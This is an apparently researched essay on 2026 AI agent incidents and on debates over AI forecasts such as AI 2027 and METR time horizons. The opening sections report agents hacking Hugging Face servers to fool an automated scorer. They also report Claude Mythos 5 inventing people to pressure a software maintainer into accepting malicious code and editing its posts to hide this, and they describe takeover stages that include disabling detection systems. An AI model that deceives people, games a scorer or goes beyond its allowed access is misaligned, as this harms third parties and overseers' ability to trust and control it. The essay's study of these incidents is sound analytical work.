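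The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period to be studied and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents involved. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up the other 5%, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in them. Readers on LessWrong, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, praised the work but disputed that it was independent. The count of agents is fairly reliable because it comes from the messages. The agents' motives are less certain because the evidence for them is the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted as they did.

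### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The second case occurred at AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues had written their critique. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had asked several models to break into a simulated network, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, ten of which involved actions against real people or organisations.

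| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI said this was the first time it had seen such risks "this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

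AISI also listed what it had done to make the behaviour more likely. Some of the instructions contained errors that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, although the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had also not forbidden it to manipulate people. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

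These two cases largely answer the question that Summerfield and colleagues had raised. Nobody had written a story about an affair or a shutdown to tempt the models, and the people they targeted were real. But both sets of agents were working on hacking tasks, which are not a neutral setting, and many of the agents faced tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. The cases show that the behaviour can occur without a script, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work.

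The actor comparison held up less well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, whereas an actor playing a gangster would stop if he learned that the gun was loaded.

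A defender of the role-play theory could say that the model treated this warning as part of the script too. That may be true, but the theory would then be compatible with any behaviour, and it would no longer reassure people that what a model does in a role-play stays there. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same test, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

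It is unclear whether this was scheming, because the conduct was covert and strategic but served the goal AISI had set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls it "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also reviewed some separate incidents involving its models and found two recurring faults, neither of which requires a hidden goal: a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

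### Flimsy bridges and ordinary cybersecurity

Skeptics replied that talk of "rogue" models excuses the people who built them. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon that September, a critic of the industry asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" The critic said that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, rather than analysing its ethics or asking why it decided to fall.

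There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI was negligent. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. But it could have expected trouble, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI wiped the old messages and, on 7 July, restarted its experiments. By the next day agents were communicating again.

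The bridge analogy is right about responsibility but wrong about what investigators need to know. When one route was blocked, the agents repeatedly looked for another, which a bridge does not do when an engineer strengthens a beam. This makes them goal-directed in the sense that observers can check. Their apparent motive also affects the repair. If they had wanted the answers, guarding the answers better could have protected OpenAI. Since they already had the answers and apparently wanted to fool a scorer, removing the impossible tasks would have done more good. Asking why the agents did it is part of the engineering and doesn't excuse anyone.

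On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI reported this on 10 September in an email to Medicare's public inbox. After Australia's prime minister announced the breach, Zack Korman made a different argument in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), calling the danger from AI mundane. He accuses "doomers" of imagining a machine so clever that it can get past any security control. Because nothing could contain such a machine by definition, he says, they neglect security and put all their hope in alignment, the effort to make AI's goals match people's.

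His point about the definition is sound, because nobody can test the claim that superintelligence would defeat every safeguard if the word is defined that way. The July incidents also support his view of present systems, because ordinary precautions worked. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face eventually locked the agents out. AISI warned, however, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

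Korman is less convincing when he treats security and alignment as competing concerns. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a chapter of lessons for each. Security can limit what an agent reaches, and alignment affects how often it tests those limits. Ordinary cybersecurity is also mostly designed to stop intruders or disloyal employees, but the attacker here was a company's own product doing an assigned task.

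Neither reply is clearly a case of moving the goalposts. Someone who always denied that AI has goals in the human sense can compare it to a bridge without changing position, because the comparison restates the denial. A person would be retreating only if they had said that models would not do such things outside staged tests, and now said that of course they do when engineers are careless. Summerfield and colleagues came closest to the first statement, but they only said that nobody knew. Accusing skeptics of this retreat would mean treating that group's question and the WIRED critic's answer as a single position.

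The July attack supports LeCun and Zador's claim that AI lacks a survival instinct, since agents gave up their own runs to help others. The blackmail experiment fits that claim less well, though a staged test is limited evidence. But LeCun and Zador had offered the missing instinct as a reason not to fear that machines would seize control, and the agents took over other people's servers without it, simply because they thought doing so might help them pass a test.

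### Whether cheating on a test is power-seeking

Risk advocates must also be judged on their predictions. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to gather resources and protect itself. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it is the basis of most warnings about power-seeking AI. A separate prediction was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei and colleagues listed it among the main problems of AI safety in 2016.

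The incidents fit the prediction about reward hacking very well. They fit the one about power only in part:

| Predicted behaviour | Hugging Face attack | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access or resources as a means to another goal | Yes, including other people's servers | Yes, on a small scale, through fake accounts |
| Deceiving people | Rarely; mostly the automated scorer | Yes, a real maintainer |
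| Avoiding being switched off | No sign of it; some agents sacrificed their runs | Not reported |
| Seeking lasting control | No sign of it in the period studied | Not reported |

Risk advocates had linked cheating to misalignment before the attack. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributed reward hacking to misalignment because the systems knew users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. That summer, Summerfield and colleagues cited the same behaviour as an example of one with a mundane explanation, comparing it to Nim's signing at random until he got his orange. Both descriptions can be true. Risk advocates who call the attack misalignment are therefore applying an old criterion, but those who say it fulfilled the prediction of power-seeking are overstating the result, which matched only part of that prediction.

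One LessWrong reader wrote that what happened in July "was already predicted long ago". The reader then admitted predicting only the general pattern, not details such as agents that recruited others to sacrifice themselves.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was just as open about her mistakes. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she got wrong before the investigation, including her assumption that the agents wanted to steal the answers. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can check that figure, because no scale exists for measuring how close an incident is to a takeover.

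She can't fairly be accused of swapping one prediction for another. In 2022 she argued that training would produce models that pursue high scores, and that a capable enough model would eventually try to seize control of the process that scores it. Cheating was always the first stage in her account, and the July attack doesn't show whether the later stages will follow. In those stages, agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, then disable the systems meant to detect it, and gradually take over the development of their successors.

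The evidence from July for Cotra's argument is mixed. The agents cooperated for days on ambitious plans to defeat the scorer, and an agent that controlled the company would control the scorer too. But the agent that coordinated much of this work seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once the others found nothing there that would help with the tasks, so the goal of passing the test both drove the attack and limited it. Cotra's argument requires later agents to have goals that outlast a test, or to recognize that lasting control is the surest way to pass every test.

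At the end of August she wrote that the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish such a hidden operation within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This deadline is more useful than the percentage, but a lack of known cases by March would not refute her, because she was forecasting an ability and a successful hidden operation would go unnoticed. A fair test would require a company to let its best agents try inside a sealed copy of its own systems, with outsiders deciding beforehand what counts as success.

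## AI 2027 and the forecast dates that moved

Cotra's deadline of February 2027 falls early in the year that the best-known AI forecast, *AI 2027*, is named after. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. His co-author Eli Lifland is a superforecaster, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The authors have since pushed their dates back and then brought them forward again, and critics have cited the dates as proof that AI doom never comes.

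### What happens in the scenario

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to do AI research. In 2025 AI agents are expensive and unreliable. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In early 2027 AI is close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. AI then gets better at improving itself, and within about a year it goes from automating coding to superintelligence.

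In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, it votes to keep racing, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds an AI that turns out to be safe. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the authors wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming too confident in one.

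He also explained why a detailed story is less likely than its main events. AI 2027 had to give the AI specific goals, for example, and he recalled thinking that those goals had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The pace of progress is therefore a better test of the forecast than whether a particular theft or vote takes place.

### The most likely year and the even-odds year

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, and the team began writing in early 2024 with that date in mind. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. The team kept 2027 anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and that it would "be annoying to change".

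When a forecaster thinks an event could happen soon but might take decades, the most likely year often comes before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 33% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 35%. The median is 2028, when the total passes 50%.

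Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, so he gave it less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. His co-authors had later medians, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move at least that fast about one time in five.

The title did mislead people. A reader of Alexander's post could learn all this on the day of publication, but the scenario's own introduction calls it the authors' "best guess" and says their goal is predictive accuracy. They did not add a note there about the most likely year and the longer medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months later. The scenario does mention uncertainty, saying for example that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold five times more slowly. But people remember a title better than a qualification halfway down the page,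 and this title named a year by which none of the authors thought AGI more likely than not.

### Which milestone, and whose date

People who compare the authors' forecasts often compare dates for different things. The authors have used four main milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- **Superhuman coder:** AI that does an AI company's programming as well as its best engineers, but about 30 times faster and in many copies. The authors used this in April 2025.
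- **Automated Coder:** AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This replaced the superhuman coder and is somewhat easier to reach.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI so good that the company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **AGI:** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

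The table lists median dates unless otherwise noted, alongside public reactions from David Sacks (then the White House adviser on AI), newspapers, and Pinker.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI 2028 | Superhuman coder 2030; AGI 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | AGI end of 2029 | AGI 2033 | Sacks: "The Doomer narratives were wrong" |
| January 2026, after the new December model | Automated Coder late 2029; AGI December 2030 | Automated Coder early 2032; AGI January 2035 | Newspapers report a delayed doomsday |
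| April 2026 | Automated Coder mid-2028; AGI about mid-2029 | Automated Coder mid-2030; AGI about mid-2033 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder November 2027; Superhuman AI Researcher end of 2028 | Automated Coder January 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 (all authors) | As for Kokotajlo | Pinker: 2027 is "about six weeks from now" |

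Medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters are. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a range of dates for each forecaster, with a 10% chance that an Automated Coder arrives before the range and a 10% chance that it arrives after. Kokotajlo's range is January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's is June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasting after *AI 2027*, has a median of January 2029 and a range that ends in January 2050.

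### METR's time horizon and the curve that reaches infinity

The forecasts have relied heavily on a measure from METR, which times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 80% of the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon doubled about every seven months until early 2024 and about every three and a half months after that.

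At the start of 2025 the best models had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 8,000 times as long, or 13 doublings. AI would reach a horizon of one working year in about seven and a half years if each doubling took seven months, and in a little over four years if each took four months.

Predicting an Automated Coder from the trend in time horizons requires guessing how long a horizon is enough and whether the doublings will speed up. AI 2027 predicts that they will, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. In one version of its April 2025 model, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond.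 Using this curve therefore assumes much of what the model was supposed to find out, and the model gave it about as much weight as steady doubling.

The more elaborate AI Futures Model, which the group published on 31 December 2025, is also sensitive to this assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the model has 33 adjustable numbers. Changing only the one that governs whether doublings get easier could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight and predicts that AI will do nearly all AI research by about 2032. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's chart more than the latest point on it. That is good advice for next year, but a forecast several years ahead also depends on whether the slope changes, which the chart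 can't yet show.

### Why the dates moved later, and what newspapers made of it

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past median forecasts and gives a reason for most of the recent changes. Lifland moved his AGI date from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after correcting errors in the April model and seeing surprising results from a METR trial. Programmers in the trial took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. In November he moved the date to 2035 because of early results from the new model, which assumed that partly automated research would speed up progress much less than the old one did.

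The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did. The forecasters' personal medians moved less because they had never entirely trusted the old model. In April 2025 the old model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, depending on the version, but Lifland's personal median was 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong.

Newspapers took the new model as a retreat. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The authors replied in late January 2026 with a list of errors in the coverage. Several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median, or presented results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's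 view. Some had also implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027.

The corrections were fair, and the mistakes made a big difference. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but a reader who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's January 2035 would see a delay of more than seven years. The authors accepted some of the blame, since they had not prominently displayed the old medians or the new most likely year.

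But the headlines were right that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a forecaster's median can move back a year every year without any change of mind, but his moved back two and a half years in nine months. He had become more doubtful, and had already said so publicly in November 2025, when he wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

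### How the authors marked their own predictions

The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
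| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0–2 months |
| AI greatly speeds up software research | Well behind schedule |

In a discussion at Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the forecasters says that uplift scored only 17% mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. They had expected uplift to grow from a higher starting point. The 17% therefore reflects a bad starting estimate more than slow growth.

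The authors reported a lower overall figure than they could have. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared publicly in 2025. AI's time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario. The corrected curve makes their forecast look more accurate, but a critic may fairly keep using the published one.

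They were more lenient about predictions without numbers, and judged most of them to be on pace. AI 2027 had predicted that AI agents would be "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, which would have been hard to get wrong. It had also predicted that chatbots in 2025 would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. Their assessment mentions the "MechaHitler" episode, in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample, but leaves open whether it counts.

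If progress had stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would have gone from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI 2027 team expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so it moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Why the dates moved earlier again

The forecast dates had already begun to move earlier again when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo now estimated that horizons were doubling every four months and Lifland every four and a half, down from five and a half for both.

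Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, because a threefold reduction saves about 1.6 doublings. This change deserves more suspicion than the others because it rests on an impression. But it is an adjusted estimate rather than a moved goalpost, because the milestone stayed the same and he announced what he had changed and why.

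By August the group had a better method. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that the factor was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that a factor of 20 would amount to an Automated Coder. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier because he also used other methods and his own judgment.

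The date depends heavily on the starting guess. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff reported that AI made them about four times faster. A METR study published in February found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A starting speed-up of 4 would put the Automated Coder in September 2027, while 1.2 would put it in May 2029. The 2025 trial is a good reason to be cautious about programmers' own estimates.

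### METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled

On 5 November 2026 METR published evidence that moved the dates much further. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

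In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (1 plus four-fifths of 0.9, or 1.72). They estimated that this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though it lagged behind the scenario on most other measures. The scenario's figure for early 2026 counted only better algorithms, whereas METR's figure covers all progress. The scenario treats algorithms as about half of AI progress, so a company whose algorithms improved twice as fast would progress only about 1.5 times as fast overall.

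The result surprised the forecasters. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in half of those a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by February 2027. Simpler projections gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

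Selecting the simulated futures that match new evidence is sound if the model is roughly right. If the model is wrong, the few that match may do so only because they combine unusual assumptions. Lifland and colleagues admit they don't know why their model failed, and say they published quickly because the subject was urgent. Several of the simpler projections also depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic's employees say about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

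METR's estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration too, it would be speeding up progress by only about a third. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about much of what it saw, which is easier because METR took no payment from Anthropic.

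The best objection is that METR's findings are evidence only about AI research. Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed the findings, argues this in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. An AI that surpassed every AI researcher might still need data from other fields before it could surpass the best lawyers or biologists, and that data could be slow to collect. METR's report does not address this, so it supports the new date for a Superhuman AI Researcher much better than it supports the 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028.

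*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly the dates move if one assumes that the acceleration causes further acceleration. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR, but she was writing for herself and had not seen the removed evidence.

### Testing Sacks's claim

Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the doomers were wrong, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints in full. He said they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He named no one, but *AI 2027* had come out four months earlier and predicted something close to this, so it is a fair test of his claim.

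*AI 2027* places the rapid take-off in 2027, and its chapter for the middle of 2025 is called "Stumbling Agents". It therefore predicted that nothing dramatic would have happened by August 2025, when Sacks declared the forecast wrong well over a year before it was due. Slower progress was a reason to expect a later date, and Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their forecasts that summer. By November 2026 the evidence had turned against Sacks, though it had not proved the forecast right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work, but also says of AI that designs its own successor, "We are not there yet".

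Sacks said that the leading models were clustering around similar scores. He was right and *AI 2027* was wrong on this point, as its authors conceded when they graded their own predictions. But *AI 2027* never predicted that one company would pull far ahead of all the others. In its scenario, China stays a few months behind OpenBrain after stealing one of its models, and the closeness of the race is the main reason OpenBrain takes risks.

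Companies kept overtaking one another, which Sacks said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". That is plausible, but the overtaking shows only that no company had achieved a rapid take-off yet. One could still do so later.

Sacks thought models were becoming specialists in areas like coding or mathematics. Companies do have different strengths, but Alexander observed that the models best at one intellectual task tend to be best at others. That counts against the idea that one general model would fall behind a set of specialists.

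Having five strong American companies makes it less likely that one of them will control everything, and Sacks was right to welcome that. But that doesn't show that AI is safe. If all five use similar methods, they may all build models with the same faults, and competition gives each a reason to test less.

**AI without its own aims.** Sacks said models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and people had to prompt them heavily and check their work. He used this to dismiss predictions of mass job losses, which *AI 2027* does not place before late 2026. His claim only slightly overstated the limits of models in 2025. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 weakened it, because agents chose a target that nobody had given them and organised hundreds of other agents to attack it. They were still working on an assigned test, so Sacks could say that people had set the ultimate objective.

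Sacks was largely right about the market in August 2025 but wrong to treat it as settling the forecast for 2027. He did hedge, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* highlighted the defensible part of his argument, that competition was spreading power among several companies.

### Pinker's six weeks

Pinker's remark that 2027 was six weeks away makes it easy to confuse the year of AGI with the year of extinction, as described earlier, although he acknowledged that Alexander had given no date for extinction. The year would only begin in six weeks, and forecasters who named it would still have until 31 December 2027 to be right.

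Pinker also used the old forecast, from April 2025, although "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" had given a new one 13 days earlier. He could have made a stronger case by quoting that title, which, like the original title, is more confident than the forecasts below it. An even chance of AGI is in the middle of the forecasts' range.

### Whether the revisions were honest

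Kokotajlo and Lifland can't yet have moved the goalposts on 2027, because the year has not started. They have also mostly avoided blurring the forecast in advance. They published each major revision with a date and reasons, even when the news was embarrassing. The revisions went in both directions. Lifland's median forecast for AGI fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, rose to 2035, and then fell again.

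Kokotajlo's forecasts give critics one good argument. His median for AGI was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026, so judging by those two dates alone, AGI was getting no closer. His longer record is more favorable to him. The group reconstructs his 2018 median as about 2070, some fifty years away, and by January 2025 his median was two and a half years away.

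In August 2026, the group spelled out that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. That condition covers the forecasts of August and November 2026, but it's a much weaker excuse for the April 2025 medians, because the group clarified it only sixteen months later.

The new forecast will also be harder to check than its date suggests. It defines a Superhuman AI Researcher by a choice between having only AI researchers and having only the best human ones, which no company will ever face. A company might have such an AI without outsiders knowing, or its staff might wrongly believe they had one. The authors could fix this by naming an observable substitute before 2027 begins. For example, they could say what METR would have to find on another visit to Anthropic at the end of the year for them to accept that they were wrong.

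## What scored forecasts show about each side

Gary Marcus scored his 2024 predictions seven out of seven, while Oliver Habryka gave them 3.25. The scores differed mainly because the predictions were loosely worded. Forecasters can avoid such disputes by agreeing beforehand on a question's wording, its deadline and the evidence that will settle it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to develop this practice. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that eminent analysts in the 1980s disagreed so deeply about the cold war that Tetlock began to question what made them experts.

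Forecasters also can't rely on vague wording if they have to state a probability. Someone who says AGI "could" arrive by 2030 will be right whatever happens. If they say 20% instead, readers can compare that with a rival's 2% and see if it later changes to 40%.

### How scoring works

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

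Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, and seven of them happen. One gave every event a 70% chance, scoring 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. The other gave every event a 95% chance and averaged 0.27, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's score in the long run, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

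### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October and brought together superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. It had 169 participants.

The organisers put the two groups in teams and offered prizes for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce agreement, but the two groups still disagreed in most categories of risk. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%, nearly eight times as high.

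By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
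| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly on the Olympiad, with Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. They had answered before ChatGPT existed, which partly excuses the error. The experts were still clearly closer on AI. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that, perhaps not much stronger than the 3.7 to 1 from the Olympiad alone.

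The superforecasters made up for their less accurate AI forecasts on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

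Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. The result therefore doesn't support skeptics who present 0.38% as the judgment of the better forecasters, or risk advocates who discard it because the superforecasters misjudged the Olympiad. The check was weak, though, because it used so few questions, many of them about subjects other than AI.

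### A panel that answers the same questions again

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists.

LEAP repeats some questions, so changes of opinion can be measured directly. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups by more than half.

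Even a carefully worded forecast is easy to misread. A heading in the institute's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, but that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the two figures together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the question is settled when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. If their standards rise as AI improves, the AI effect could delay the answer.

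### Forecasts and results since 2025

Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his October 2026 comparison of forecasts with outcomes includes his own answers as well as other people's. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 it had scored 94%. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

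Todd says he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He says he also misjudged how steady growth looks on a benchmark. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

A group with strong views about danger did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found their median forecasts close on most benchmarks. The forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, too low on a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual) and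 too high on a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
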